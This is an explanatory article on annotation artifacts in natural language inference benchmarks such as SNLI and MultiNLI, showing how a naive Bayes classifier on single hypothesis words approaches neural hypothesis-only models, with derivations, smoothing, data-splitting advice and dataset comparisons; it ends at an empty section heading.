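# Give-away words in text benchmarks: how a naive Bayes classifier on single words can come close to a neural model

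## Entailment benchmarks and the idea of a give-away word

A benchmark in language processing is a collection of texts with correct answers attached. Researchers score a model by its accuracy, the share of answers it gets right. The score is meant to reflect a wider ability, such as understanding what a sentence implies. On several well-known benchmarks, a program that only counts words scores far above chance, because certain words appear mostly with one answer. The best-studied cases are datasets for natural language inference.

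Natural language inference (NLI), also known as textual entailment, is the task of labelling how one sentence, the premise, relates to another, the hypothesis. The label is entailment if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it could be either. Take the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." The hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, because the dogs may or may not be puppies chasing a stick. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, because the dogs cannot run and sit at once. The example comes from *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015), which introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI).

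### Why the label should depend on both sentences

Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, gives the reverse example, with one hypothesis and three premises. The hypothesis is "Two children are swimming in the pool." Tsuchiya labels it entailment when the premise is "Two boys are swimming in the pool," neutral when it is "Two girls are playing basketball," and contradiction when it is "Two women are swimming in the pool." Someone who reads only the hypothesis has no grounds for choosing any of the three labels.

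The neutral label in that set is debatable. Whether two sentences contradict each other depends on whether they describe the same event. Bowman and colleagues discuss two sentences about a boat sinking, one set in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. They contradict each other if there was one sinking and are neutral if there may have been two. For SNLI, Bowman and colleagues dealt with this by tying both sentences to a single scene. Under that convention, the girls playing basketball are probably the children in the hypothesis, and many annotators would call the pair a contradiction, though they would still need the premise to decide.

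In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) say that interesting inference should depend on both the premise and the hypothesis. They concede that a model without the premise might use world knowledge, which they regard as defensible language understanding, though outside the spirit of the task. For example, "Paris is the capital of France" is true whatever the premise. Most SNLI hypotheses, however, describe people and animals in one particular photograph, and general knowledge cannot settle whether a man in an unseen photograph is asleep.

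### How workers wrote SNLI

Earlier NLI datasets were small. The Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE) challenges, a series of competitions that began in the mid-2000s, each offered fewer than a thousand examples, too few to train neural networks. Bowman and colleagues therefore recruited about 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

Each worker received a caption from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 descriptions of some 30,000 photographs, but did not see the photograph. The worker had to write three new captions: one that was definitely a true description of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. The original caption became the premise, and the three new ones became its entailment, neutral and contradiction hypotheses. The instructions used the dogs in the field as a worked example, so all the workers saw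 the same three model answers. This produced 570,152 pairs, with 10,000 set aside for development, 10,000 for testing and the rest for training. MultiNLI, SNLI's best-known successor, follows a similar procedure but takes its premises from nine sources of written and spoken American English, as *Lost in Inference* (2024) describes.

In this procedure, workers know the label before they write the sentence. A worker writing the third caption knows that it has to be false, so the worker's habits for inventing false captions enter the data under a single label. Poliak and colleagues call such datasets elicited, and separate them from datasets in which people only judge ready-made pairs. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave the SNLI instructions to GPT-4 and two other language models, which wrote hypotheses that were even easier to label without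 the premise.

Bowman and colleagues checked about a tenth of the pairs by asking four more people to label each one. At least three of the five labels agreed in 98% of these cases, and the majority label matched the original writer's intention in 91.2%. That is a good result, but the check only tests whether each pair deserves its label, so it cannot show that a word keeps appearing under one label across thousands of pairs. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) likewise note in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that the patterns they found do not make any particular example incorrect.

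### Words as evidence

A unigram is a single word that a classifier uses as evidence, without regard to order or context. A bag of words represents a text by the words it contains and their counts. "A man bit a dog" and "A dog bit a man" yield the same bag if one ignores capital letters: two of "a", and one each of "man", "bit" and "dog". A naive Bayes classifier can work on such a bag. It treats the words as independent given the label and multiplies their evidence, so it cannot tell which verb a "not" belongs to.

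That sounds like a hopeless tool for inference. But one pair in SNLI's development set has the premise "A man inspects the uniform of a figure in some East Asian country" and the hypothesis "The man is sleeping". All five annotators chose contradiction, and a guesser could have got there from the word "sleeping". Proebsting and Poliak counted words in a portion of SNLI with 133,629 training pairs. "Sleeping" has a frequency of 1,747 in the hypotheses, and 84% of the time the label is contradiction. They use a measure that Poliak and colleagues had applied to NLI in 2018:

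p(l|w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

The denominator counts how often word w occurs in the hypotheses, and the numerator counts how many of those occurrences carry label l. With three equally common labels, a word unrelated to the label should score about one third for each. A give-away word is one whose presence alone strongly indicates one label in a given dataset, and Proebsting and Poliak set the threshold at 0.8. The same word may not be a give-away in another dataset. "Sleeping" predicts contradiction in SNLI because Flickr captions mostly describe people doing things, most of which they could not do while asleep, and not because the word's meaning makes a sentence false.

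Withholding the premise tests how well a classifier can do with such words. A hypothesis-only model is an NLI classifier trained and tested on hypotheses alone. It is the NLI version of a partial-input baseline, a model that lacks part of the input the task is supposed to require. A full-input model receives the whole input, which in NLI is the premise and the hypothesis.

Researchers usually compare a hypothesis-only model with the majority baseline, the accuracy of always predicting the most frequent label. Tsuchiya counts 3,368 entailments among the 9,824 SNLI test pairs with an agreed label, which makes the majority baseline 34.3%. On SICK, an older and smaller NLI dataset, 56.7% of the test pairs are neutral. A hypothesis-only model with an accuracy of 56% would therefore be far above the baseline on SNLI but slightly below it on SICK.

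### Artifacts and shortcuts

Gururangan and colleagues introduced the term "annotation artifacts" for patterns in the data that come from how the writing task is framed. These patterns correlate with the label because of how people (or language models) wrote the dataset, and they exist whether or not any model uses them.

A shortcut, by contrast, is something a model does. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions, such as real-world use. In a toy experiment, they trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the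 same layout. Its accuracy fell to random guessing on pictures that broke the link between shape and position, because it had learned to use the objects' position and ignore their shape.

At least three rules would have classified the original pictures correctly, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). A test set with the same regularities as the training set cannot show which rule a model has learned, however large it is. SNLI's test set has this weakness. Bowman and colleagues made sure that no Flickr caption appears in more than one of the training, development and test sets, so a model cannot benefit from having already seen a premise. But the training and test hypotheses come from the same writing procedure, so a rule that predicts contradiction from the word "sleeping" works on both.

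Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether baselines that lack the intended features score surprisingly well. They add that a strong baseline shows that the benchmark score is poor evidence of the real ability, but does not show that neural networks are incapable of it.

### Earlier warnings

Even before SNLI, researchers suspected that simple word statistics could do well on entailment. Poliak and colleagues cite MacCartney, who in 2009 ran a simple bag-of-words model on the first three RTE challenges. On the third test set, which asked only whether the premise entailed the hypothesis, the model scored 63%, better than more than half of the competing teams. MacCartney also used the model's scores to compare the difficulty of the challenges. By this measure, the second was about 4 percentage points easier than the first, and the third about 9 points easier. The model matched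 each hypothesis word with the most similar premise word, so its results showed that word overlap was enough to do fairly well on these tests, but not whether a model needed the premise at all.

The Story Cloze task exposed that second problem. A model receives the first four sentences of a story and two candidate endings, and has to pick the right one. The designers had the same worker write both endings of a pair so that differences in personal style would not help, and they required each ending to make sense on its own. Nine baseline systems scored close to chance (50%).

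In *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017) identified the right ending to a story with 72.4% accuracy, using a linear classifier that never received the story. It used only the length of an ending and short sequences of words and characters. Cai, Tu and Gimpel got 72.5% from the endings alone at about the same time. Schwartz and colleagues also tested a neural language model that did process the story. It reached 67.7%, and combining it with the style classifier raised the accuracy to 75.2%, then the best result on the task. Their explanation is that the same person writes differently when asked for a wrong ending. Wrong endings were slightly shorter, had fewer pronouns and used more negative language. SNLI's workers had a very similar assignment each time they wrote a false caption.

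Three independent studies that appeared in 2018 then trained NLI models on the hypotheses alone, without the premises. Tsuchiya trained naive Bayes on the single words of the hypotheses. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that counts words and pairs of adjacent words. Poliak and colleagues used a recurrent neural network and covered ten datasets; they also cite an unpublished course project that had made the same discovery on SNLI. On SNLI, all three studies reached accuracies between 63% and 69%, roughly twice the majority baseline. Since such different classifiers reached similar accuracies, the information must lie in the hypotheses themselves, and a simple classifier can extract it.

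Tsuchiya also found that naive Bayes did no better than the majority baseline on SICK. Like SNLI, SICK draws on Flickr captions, but its makers derived the sentences with hand-written rules, which Tsuchiya suggests may explain the result. This is plausible, but SICK also has only 4,500 training pairs, compared with SNLI's 549,367, so the classifier might have had too few examples to detect an existing pattern.

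### What the comparison is about

The claim that naive Bayes comes close to a neural model mostly applies when neither model sees the premise. Proebsting and Poliak trained naive Bayes on unigrams from SNLI hypotheses and fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained neural language model, on the same hypotheses. Naive Bayes reached an accuracy of 0.64 and BERT reached 0.72. BERT can use word order and context, which raised its accuracy by eight percentage points.

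Models that read both sentences score much higher than models that see only the hypothesis. The last result listed on the Stanford NLP Group's page for the dataset, *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus*, is an accuracy of 93.1% from 2021. That figure is for the standard test set, while Proebsting and Poliak evaluated on 6,525 pairs, so the numbers are not exactly comparable, but the gap is far too wide for this to matter. Anyone who reports that naive Bayes nearly matches a neural network on SNLI without saying what input the network had will mislead readers.

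The question is then how much of a hypothesis-only neural model's advantage over the majority baseline can be explained by single words, and by which ones. Comparing two models that were not given the premise cannot show whether a full-input model with 93% accuracy relies on the same words.

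## Training a naive Bayes classifier on single words

Training a naive Bayes classifier takes one pass through the data to count how often each word occurs under each label. The classifier then scores a new sentence by combining the counts for the words in it. It is quick to run, and its predictions are easy to analyze because each word contributes separately to the score.

### From Bayes' rule to word counts

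Let d be a sentence made up of the words w1 to wn. The classifier should choose the label l with the highest p(l|d), the probability of the label given the sentence. Counting whole sentences cannot provide this probability, since most sentences occur only once. Bayes' rule turns the problem around:

p(l|d) = p(l) × p(d|l) / p(d)

The prior, p(l), is the share of training examples with label l. The likelihood, p(d|l), is the probability of finding sentence d among the examples with that label. The denominator is the same for every label, so it can be dropped without changing which label scores highest.

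The likelihood still refers to a whole sentence. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, break it down by ignoring word order and treating the words as independent given the label, so that their probabilities can simply be multiplied. With "∝" for "proportional to", the result is:

p(l|d) ∝ p(l) × p(w1|l) × … × p(wn|l)

Dividing each label's product by the sum of the products for all labels gives probabilities that add up to 1. The factor p(w|l) is the number of times w occurs under label l, divided by the number of all words under that label. It is easy to confuse with p(l|w), which divides the same count by all occurrences of w. For example, "sleeping" makes up a small share of the words in contradictions, although most of its occurrences are in contradictions.

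In practice, programs add logarithms:

score(l) = log p(l) + log p(w1|l) + … + log p(wn|l)

Adding the logarithms of the probabilities, instead of multiplying the probabilities, keeps the ranking of the labels the same and avoids products so small that a computer rounds them to zero. In this form, each word adds a fixed amount to each label's score, whatever the other words are.

### How give-away words enter the product

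Bayes' rule also applies to a single word: p(w|l) = p(l|w) × p(w) / p(l). Domingos and Pazzani (1997), in *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*, use this step in an example with two equally common labels. Making the substitution for all n words, and dropping each p(w) because it is the same for every label, gives:

p(l|w1…wn) ∝ p(l)^(1−n) × p(l|w1) × … × p(l|wn)

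The classifier therefore multiplies the values of p(l|w), the same quantity that defines a give-away word. Each p(l|w) includes the prior p(l) once, so the product over n words includes it n times, and dividing by p(l)^(n−1) removes the extra copies. Suppose 60% of the examples in a two-label dataset are "safe", and a sentence has five uninformative words, each with p(safe|w) = 0.6. Without the correction, the probability of "safe" would rise to 0.88 instead of staying at 0.6.

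If the labels are equally common, the power of p(l) is the same for each label and cancels. In that case, if a sentence has one give-away word with a probability of 0.8 for a label, and all its other words are equally common under every label, the classifier gives the sentence a probability of 0.8 for that label.

Naive Bayes can make a confident prediction without a give-away word. SNLI hypotheses have about eight words on average. If eight words each have p(l|w) = 0.4 for the same label and 0.3 for each of the other two, they are all well below the 0.8 threshold, yet together they give the first label a probability of 0.83. A high naive Bayes score therefore shows that single words predict the label, but finding out whether a few strong words or many weak ones are responsible takes a separate step.

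The identity is exact if p(l) in the correction is the label's share of all words and the prior is its share of all sentences. These shares are equal if sentences have the same average length under every label. Otherwise, the classifier multiplies by the share of sentences once and divides by the share of words n times.

### A worked example

Suppose the three NLI labels are equally common, and "sleeping" and "outdoors" occur with the following invented frequencies per 1,000 words of text with each label. The words "a" and "man" are equally frequent under all three labels, so they cancel out.

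| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sleeping", per 1,000 words | 2 | 4 | 34 |
| "outdoors", per 1,000 words | 30 | 5 | 5 |
| p(l\|sleeping) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| p(l\|outdoors) | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Product of the two | 0.0375 | 0.0125 | 0.10625 |
| Product divided by the sum (0.15625) | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.68 |

The classifier labels the hypothesis "A man sleeping outdoors" a contradiction, with a probability of 0.68. It would do so even if the premise were "A man naps on a park bench".

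The log form gives the same answer. "Sleeping" is 17 times as frequent under contradiction as under entailment, which adds log 17 = 2.83 in favour of contradiction. "Outdoors" is six times as frequent under entailment, which subtracts log 6 = 1.79. The remaining 1.04 corresponds to odds of about 2.8 to 1 for contradiction over entailment, which matches their probabilities of 0.68 and 0.24.

### Zero counts and smoothing

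Suppose the training data has exactly 1,000 words per label, and "quietly" occurs once under entailment, once under neutral and never under contradiction. For "A man sleeping quietly outdoors", the contradiction product then includes a factor of zero. The classifier assigns a probability of 0.75 to entailment, 0.25 to neutral and 0 to contradiction, even though 34 contradictions contain "sleeping" and "quietly" occurs only twice in the whole dataset.

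The usual remedy is add-one smoothing, also known as Laplace smoothing:

p(w|l) = (count(w, l) + 1) / (N + V)

N is the number of words under label l, and V is the number of different words in the training data. Jurafsky and Martin stress that V has to be counted across all labels. If each label had its own V, a label with a smaller vocabulary would get a smaller denominator, which would unfairly raise its word probabilities.

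With smoothing, the counts for entailment, neutral and contradiction become 3, 5 and 35 for "sleeping", 31, 6 and 6 for "outdoors", and 2, 2 and 1 for "quietly". The denominators are equal here and cancel out. Multiplying the counts for each class gives 186, 60 and 210, so the probabilities are 0.41, 0.13 and 0.46. "Quietly" still lowers the probability of contradiction, but no longer makes it zero.

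After smoothing, a zero count still leads to a low probability if there is enough data behind it. If the training set were a hundred times larger with the same relative frequencies, "quietly" would occur 100 times under entailment, 100 times under neutral and still never under contradiction. The smoothed probability of contradiction would be only 0.02.

The classifier skips words that occur nowhere in the training data. In an example by Jurafsky and Martin, the training data are five film reviews and the test review is "predictable with no fun". None of the five contains "with", so the classifier uses only the other three words.

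### Why the label can be right when the probability is wrong

Words in real sentences are not independent. Proebsting and Poliak found that "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in the hypotheses that GPT-4 wrote for them. In that dataset, 92% of the occurrences of "swimming" and 91% of those of "pool" are in contradictions. If the other two labels share the remainder equally, naive Bayes, which treats the two words as independent, gives contradiction a probability of more than 0.99. But "pool" adds almost no information once "swimming" is there, so the probability should be close to 0.92, which leads to the same label.

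Domingos and Pazzani generalized this, arguing that accuracy depends only on which label the classifier ranks first. If the true probabilities of two labels are 0.51 and 0.49, and naive Bayes estimates 0.99 and 0.01, the estimates are far off, but the classifier still makes the best possible decision because it picks the more probable label.

They also analyzed a case in which one feature is an exact copy of another, so naive Bayes counts the same evidence twice. Let p be the probability of the first label given the duplicated feature, and q its probability given a third, independent feature. The correct rule predicts the first label if q > 1 − p. Naive Bayes predicts it if q > (1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²). For p = 0.7 the thresholds are 0.30 and 0.16, so naive Bayes is wrong only if q lies between them. Over all combinations of p and q, the two rules disagree in just under a tenth of cases.

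This fits the experiments in the same paper. Naive Bayes was more accurate than a leading decision-tree program on 19 of 28 datasets and less accurate on the other 9. The average dependence between features explained only about 4% of the variation in the difference in their accuracy.

The probabilities from naive Bayes are a poor measure of confidence, so a rule such as "delete every example that naive Bayes labels with more than 95% certainty" will remove far more examples than the threshold suggests. A low score also does not show that a dataset is free of give-away patterns. Naive Bayes can only learn rules that add up evidence from separate features, and Domingos and Pazzani show that it fails even on some of those. If a label applied whenever exactly one of two words was present, each word alone could look uninformative, and naive Bayes would miss a pattern that a neural network can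 easily learn.

### Other simple classifiers

Logistic regression is the closest alternative. It also gives each word a weight and adds up the weights, but it fits all the weights together to predict the labels as well as possible. If "swimming" and "pool" always occur together, it can divide the weight between them and avoid counting the evidence twice.

Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, compared naive Bayes with logistic regression. They proved that with unlimited training data, logistic regression has an error rate no higher than naive Bayes. But naive Bayes can get close to the error rate it would reach with unlimited data using far fewer examples. The number it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of features, while the number logistic regression needs can grow in proportion to the number of features. In tests on 15 datasets, naive Bayes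 typically had the lower error rate at first, and logistic regression caught up or overtook it as the training set grew. The exceptions were mostly small datasets, which may have had too few examples for logistic regression to catch up.

It is not clear how far this carries over to words. The proof for naive Bayes assumes that no feature is extremely rare, and most words are. The intuition behind it also requires a fair share of the features to be informative, which may not be true if a few give-away words carry most of the signal. In *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, Xue and Titterington ran further experiments and simulations, and question whether the two regimes are reliable at all. Running both classifiers is safest. Naive Bayes may well do better on a benchmark with a few hundred examples, but on one the size of SNLI, its score is better treated as a lower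 limit on what single words can predict.

Text length also affects how well naive Bayes does against other classifiers. *Baselines and Bigrams* (Wang and Manning, 2012) compared it with a support vector machine (SVM), another classifier that adds up word weights, on tasks such as telling positive from negative reviews. On single sentences from film reviews, averaging 21 words, naive Bayes reached 77.9% and the SVM 76.2%. On full-length reviews from the film site IMDb, averaging 231 words, naive Bayes reached 83.55% and the SVM 86.95%. Replacing the SVM with logistic regression gave similar results. Longer texts give naive Bayes more chances to count the same evidence twice. NLI hypotheses are shorter than either kind of review text, which favours naive Bayes, although SNLI has more than 50 times as many training examples as the film sentences.

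Wang and Manning also combined naive Bayes with an SVM. Their NBSVM multiplies each word feature by its naive Bayes weight, the logarithm of the ratio between its frequencies under the two labels, and then trains an SVM on the result. With single words it scored 78.1% on the film sentences and 88.29% on the IMDb reviews, better than either method alone. Adding pairs of adjacent words raised these figures to 79.4% and 91.22%. NBSVM with word pairs is therefore a good way to measure how much a simple classifier can extract, but plain naive Bayes on single words is better for finding out which words are responsible.

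### What the classifier reads

For NLI, the classifier should receive only the hypotheses. If both sentences go into one bag of words, "sleeping" in the premise counts as the same word as "sleeping" in the hypothesis. Since every SNLI caption has one hypothesis of each label, premise words are spread almost evenly over the three labels. Including them pulls p(l|w) towards one third and hides the give-away words.

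Because the labels are spread evenly across SNLI premises, a classifier trained on the premises alone should score about one third. A much higher score would point to a mistake in handling the data. Other datasets may leak the label through a different part of the input, such as the question or the answer options, so it is worth training a separate classifier on each part.

### How to count the words

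McCallum and Nigam (1998) explain in *A Comparison of Event Models for Naive Bayes Text Classification* that two different classifiers are called naive Bayes. The multinomial version, derived above, has one factor for every word in the text. The Bernoulli version records only whether a word is present, and has one factor for every word in the vocabulary, including 1 − p(w|l) for each absent word.

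The Bernoulli version can understate how well single words predict a dataset's labels. Across five collections of web pages, newsgroup posts and news articles, McCallum and Nigam found that the multinomial version made 27% fewer errors on average. On science web pages, its best accuracy was 54%, against 41% for the Bernoulli version. On university web pages, the Bernoulli version was ahead, 87% to 86%. Wang and Manning found the two comparable only for unigrams on short texts, and call comparisons with a Bernoulli baseline untrustworthy. Bernoulli predictions are also hard to attribute to give-away words, because thousands of absent words influence each one.

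A third option keeps the multinomial formula but counts each word at most once per text. O'Connor (2020), in the lecture *text classification with naive Bayes*, gives a toy example of why this can help. "Love" makes up 7 of the 16 words in three positive reviews, but five of the seven come from one review. The lecture also reprints 2002 results by Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan, in which this change raised naive Bayes accuracy on full film reviews from 78.7% to 81.0%. Wang and Manning found the difference negligible for short texts.

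None of these versions is designed to use the length of a text. McCallum and Nigam note that the multinomial version assumes that length carries no information about the label. The wrong story endings that Schwartz and colleagues studied were slightly shorter than the right ones, so this assumption can be false in datasets that need checking. Eyheramendy and colleagues (2003), in *On the Naive Bayes Model for Text Categorization*, found that relaxing the assumption generally does not change performance. A word classifier may miss a length artifact, so anyone who suspects one should test length separately.

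Keeping capital letters can split a word's count. Proebsting and Poliak kept them, so their list of SNLI give-away words has separate entries for "tv" (207 occurrences) and "TV" (177). Merged, the two would rank well above "naked" (248), which now comes before both. But converting everything to lower case can destroy information. Among the hypotheses written by the language model Mistral, those containing "There" with a capital are entailments 99% of the time, and those containing "The" are contradictions 81% of the time. A capital usually marks the first word of a sentence, so a case-sensitive classifier has a little information about word order. The BERT version in the same study ignores case, so it lacked this information.

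Punctuation needs a deliberate decision too. If a program splits the text only at spaces, "sleeping" and "sleeping." become two words with separate counts. If it deletes punctuation, it may delete evidence. Pang and colleagues drew up a list of seven negative cues for film reviews, with the help of word counts, and it included the question mark and the exclamation mark. The default settings of scikit-learn, the software library that Proebsting and Poliak used, convert text to lower case and drop punctuation and one-letter words, so anyone who keeps the defaults accepts several of the choices described here.

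Removing stop words, very frequent words such as "the" and "a", is a bad idea when looking for artifacts, though many text classifiers do it. McCallum and Nigam found that a stop list lowered accuracy on university web pages because it removed "my", an excellent sign of a student's homepage. A typical stop list would also remove "to", "for", "his" and "from", which are give-away words for neutral in the NLI data from GPT-4, and "not", which is one for contradiction in Mistral's data.

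Rare words cause the opposite error. A word that occurs once has p(l|w) = 1 for its label, so it looks like a perfect clue, but one occurrence is too few to show that it is. With three equally common labels of equal length, add-one smoothing reduces this to 0.5, but thousands of such words can still let the classifier memorise its training sentences, so its accuracy on those sentences is not useful evidence. Dropping words below a minimum count makes the word lists easier to read and probably has little effect on the score. Pang and colleagues kept words that appeared at least four times and found that lower cut-offs made no significant difference.

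### How to split the data

Exact duplicates across the training and test data inflate the score if they carry the same label, since the classifier can recognise a test sentence it has already seen. But when workers wrote the sentences for the dataset, repetition may be part of the artifact. SNLI's instructions discouraged workers from reusing the same sentence, presumably because some would otherwise have done so. Removing every repeated hypothesis would hide that habit. Reporting the score with and without duplicates is better, because a large drop when they are removed shows that the classifier relied on whole repeated sentences.

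Sentences written for the same premise should stay together in one split, because separating them can make the score too low as well as too high. Suppose a caption mentions a unicycle, and so do all three of its hypotheses. If the entailment and neutral hypotheses are in the training data and the contradiction is in the test data, the classifier treats "unicycle" as evidence against contradiction, the correct label. A random split of such triples therefore makes the score too low. In a dataset where related sentences share a label, such as several rewordings of one harmful request, a random split makes the score too high.

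The last choice is which data to fit the classifier on. If the benchmark has a training split, one can fit on that and score on the test split, which shows whether a model trained on the benchmark could benefit from the give-away words. If there is only a test set, one can use cross-validation, splitting the examples into ten parts, for example, and scoring each part with a classifier trained on the other nine. This shows whether words predict labels within the test set. The two results can differ widely, for example if the benchmark's makers cleaned only the test set or took the training and test sets from different sources. A report of the score should always state which procedure produced it.

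Cross-validation inside a test set also leaves less training data. Ten-fold cross-validation on Proebsting and Poliak's evaluation pairs would train the classifier on about 5,900 pairs at a time, less than a twentieth of their training set. Many informative words would be too rare to help, so a low score would be weak evidence that the test set has no give-away words.

Cross-validation also makes it harder to avoid peeking at test data. Jurafsky and Martin point out that every example eventually serves as test data, so any look at the data while choosing features can inflate the result. The film-review experiments that O'Connor reprints illustrate the risk. Two people wrote lists of positive and negative words from intuition, and counting those words classified 58% and 64% of the reviews correctly. The list with the question mark and the exclamation mark reached 69%, but the people who wrote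 it had consulted word counts from the whole collection, including the test reviews. Jurafsky and Martin recommend setting aside a fixed test set and using cross-validation only within the training data. If a benchmark is too small for that, the person running the check should settle the word-splitting rules and the smoothing before looking at any scores, and repeat any selection of words from scratch within each set of nine training parts.

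## Comparing naive Bayes with neural models on entailment datasets

When neither model sees the premise, a neural network usually outperforms a word-counting classifier by only a few percentage points. The earliest measurements come from SNLI and MultiNLI.

### SNLI and MultiNLI

Gururangan and colleagues used fastText's word and word-pair counts to label the SNLI test hypotheses, and got 67.0% right, against a majority baseline of 34.3%. MultiNLI has a "matched" test set, from the same genres as the training data, and a "mismatched" one from other genres. fastText scored 53.9% and 52.3% on them, against majority baselines of 35.4% and 35.2%. Its accuracy was only 1.6 points lower on the mismatched set, so most of the cues probably come from how people write for a given label rather than from the subject matter. Logistic regression on short sequences of words and characters gave similar results,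 as did a neural NLI model that received no premise.

Poliak and colleagues used a recurrent network that reads the hypothesis word by word in both directions, starting from pretrained word vectors. It scored 69.0% on the SNLI test set, and 55.5% and 55.2% on MultiNLI's two development sets. Tsuchiya's naive Bayes classifier, which used only single words, scored about 63% on SNLI. The SNLI scores therefore rise from about 63% with single words to 67% with word pairs and 69% with whole sentences, although the three studies also trained their classifiers differently.

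In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) trained logistic regression on the words and word pairs in MultiNLI's hypotheses. It scored 54.3% on the matched development set, where Poliak and colleagues' network scored only 1.2 points higher.

Word choice gives away the label more than outward form does, at least on SNLI. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) measured how well six surface features of a text separate the labels, using AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random example of one label above a random example of another. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The surface features reached 0.641 on MultiNLI and 0.591 on SNLI, but SNLI is much easier than MultiNLI for classifiers that use the words.

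In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) trained ELECTRA-Small, a compact pretrained network, on SNLI's hypotheses alone and got 61.6%, slightly less than naive Bayes. The same network reached 89.4% with both sentences, so it was capable of learning the task. Román Jaimes argues that the hypothesis-only score should replace the majority baseline as the floor for judging NLI models. That is sensible, but the floor on SNLI would be 62% with this network and 72% with BERT, so it should be the highest score from several classifiers.

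### Ten datasets and four exact ties

Poliak and colleagues' network beat the majority baseline on six of the ten datasets they ran it on. The figures are test accuracies, except for MultiNLI, where they come from the matched development set.

| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Pairs | Majority baseline | Hypothesis-only network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | Sentences with a noun in place of a pronoun | 3,400 | 49.95% | 49.95% |
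| ADD-1 | Sentences with one adjective more or less | 5,000 | 85.27% | 85.27% |
| SICK | Rule-based edits of existing sentences | 10,000 | 56.87% | 56.87% |
| MPE | Simplified photo captions | 10,000 | 42.40% | 42.40% |
| SciTail | Science questions and answers as statements | 25,000 | 60.04% | 66.56% |
| JOCI | Automatically generated statements | 30,000 | 57.26% | 62.61% |
| FN+ | Sentences with one word replaced | 150,000 | 57.48% | 61.11% |
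| SPR | Templates about a participant in an event | 150,000 | 65.44% | 86.57% |
| MultiNLI | Crowd workers writing for a given label | 425,000 | 35.45% | 55.52% |
| SNLI | Crowd workers writing for a given label | 550,000 | 34.28% | 69.00% |

On the first four datasets, the network gave every pair the most frequent label. This may be because nobody wrote the hypotheses in these datasets with a label in mind. For MPE, a program simplified a photo caption, and people then judged it against four captions of either the same photograph or a different one. A caption about children sitting on grass would be ordinary in both cases, so its words give little hint of the label. For ADD-1, the makers inserted or removed an adjective before a noun and asked workers whether the new sentence followed from the old one. The answer depends on what the old sentence implied.

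DPR tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. The premise "People raise dogs because they are obedient" yields one hypothesis in which the dogs are obedient and another in which the people are. Counting words helps little because the two hypotheses share almost all their words. But as Poliak and colleagues point out, the hypothesis contains almost everything in the premise, which ought to help a model that sees only the hypothesis. A current language model could probably choose the sensible hypothesis from general knowledge, so a high score from one would not be evidence of an annotation artifact.

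The four ties are also the four smallest datasets, so the network may have had too few examples to find usable clues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found a similar failure when they tried to reproduce a published accuracy of 47.3% on an RTE dataset. That figure was exactly the share of entailments among the dataset's 277 development pairs, which suggests that the original model had given every pair the same answer. Their own three training runs averaged 62.9%. That model was given both sentences and trained on data without nouns, but here too, a score that matches the share of one label to the last decimal is a reason to check the predictions.

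Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work in which features such as the presence of negation were highly predictive of SICK's labels, but Tsuchiya's naive Bayes classifier did not benefit from them.

The six datasets above the baseline do not all have the same weakness. SNLI and MultiNLI show the largest gains relative to the baseline, as expected for datasets whose hypotheses people wrote. But the network also gained 6.5 points on SciTail and 5.4 on JOCI, where people only judged the pairs. One possible reason for the gain on SciTail is that the same hypothesis can appear with several premises, so a classifier can benefit from learning that a particular statement is usually entailed.

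On SPR, the network beat 80.6%, the best published result for models that use both the premise and the hypothesis. SPR's templates produce hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient". The network labeled both correctly, which is possible without the premise because experts are sentient and campaigns are not. It failed on phrases like "Each side", where the noun alone does not show whether the subject is sentient.

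FN+ has an artifact that a word count would mostly miss. Its makers replaced one word of a sentence, sometimes with a substitute that made the sentence ungrammatical. For example, "That is the way the system works" becomes "That is the way the framework works", which is an entailment, or "That is the way the system creations", which is not. The network correctly labelled 76% of the non-entailments and 44% of the entailments, compared with 57% and 43% for guessing in proportion to label frequency. Few frequent words in FN+ are strongly associated with one label, so Poliak and colleagues checked 200 hypotheses for grammar.

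| Network's prediction | Grammatical when the prediction was right | Grammatical when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Entailed | 88% | 38% |
| Not entailed | 20% | 68% |

Entailed hypotheses were grammatical far more often than the others, and the network's predictions partly followed the grammar. Naive Bayes cannot do this because it uses single words without their positions. "Creations", for example, is a valid noun, and the sentence is ungrammatical only because the word appears where a verb belongs.

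The words in ANLI, a later dataset, reveal less about the label than those in SNLI or MultiNLI. Its writers had to produce hypotheses that would fool a strong model. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained their logistic regression on each of its three rounds and scored between 42.0% and 43.1%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

### Language models in place of crowd workers

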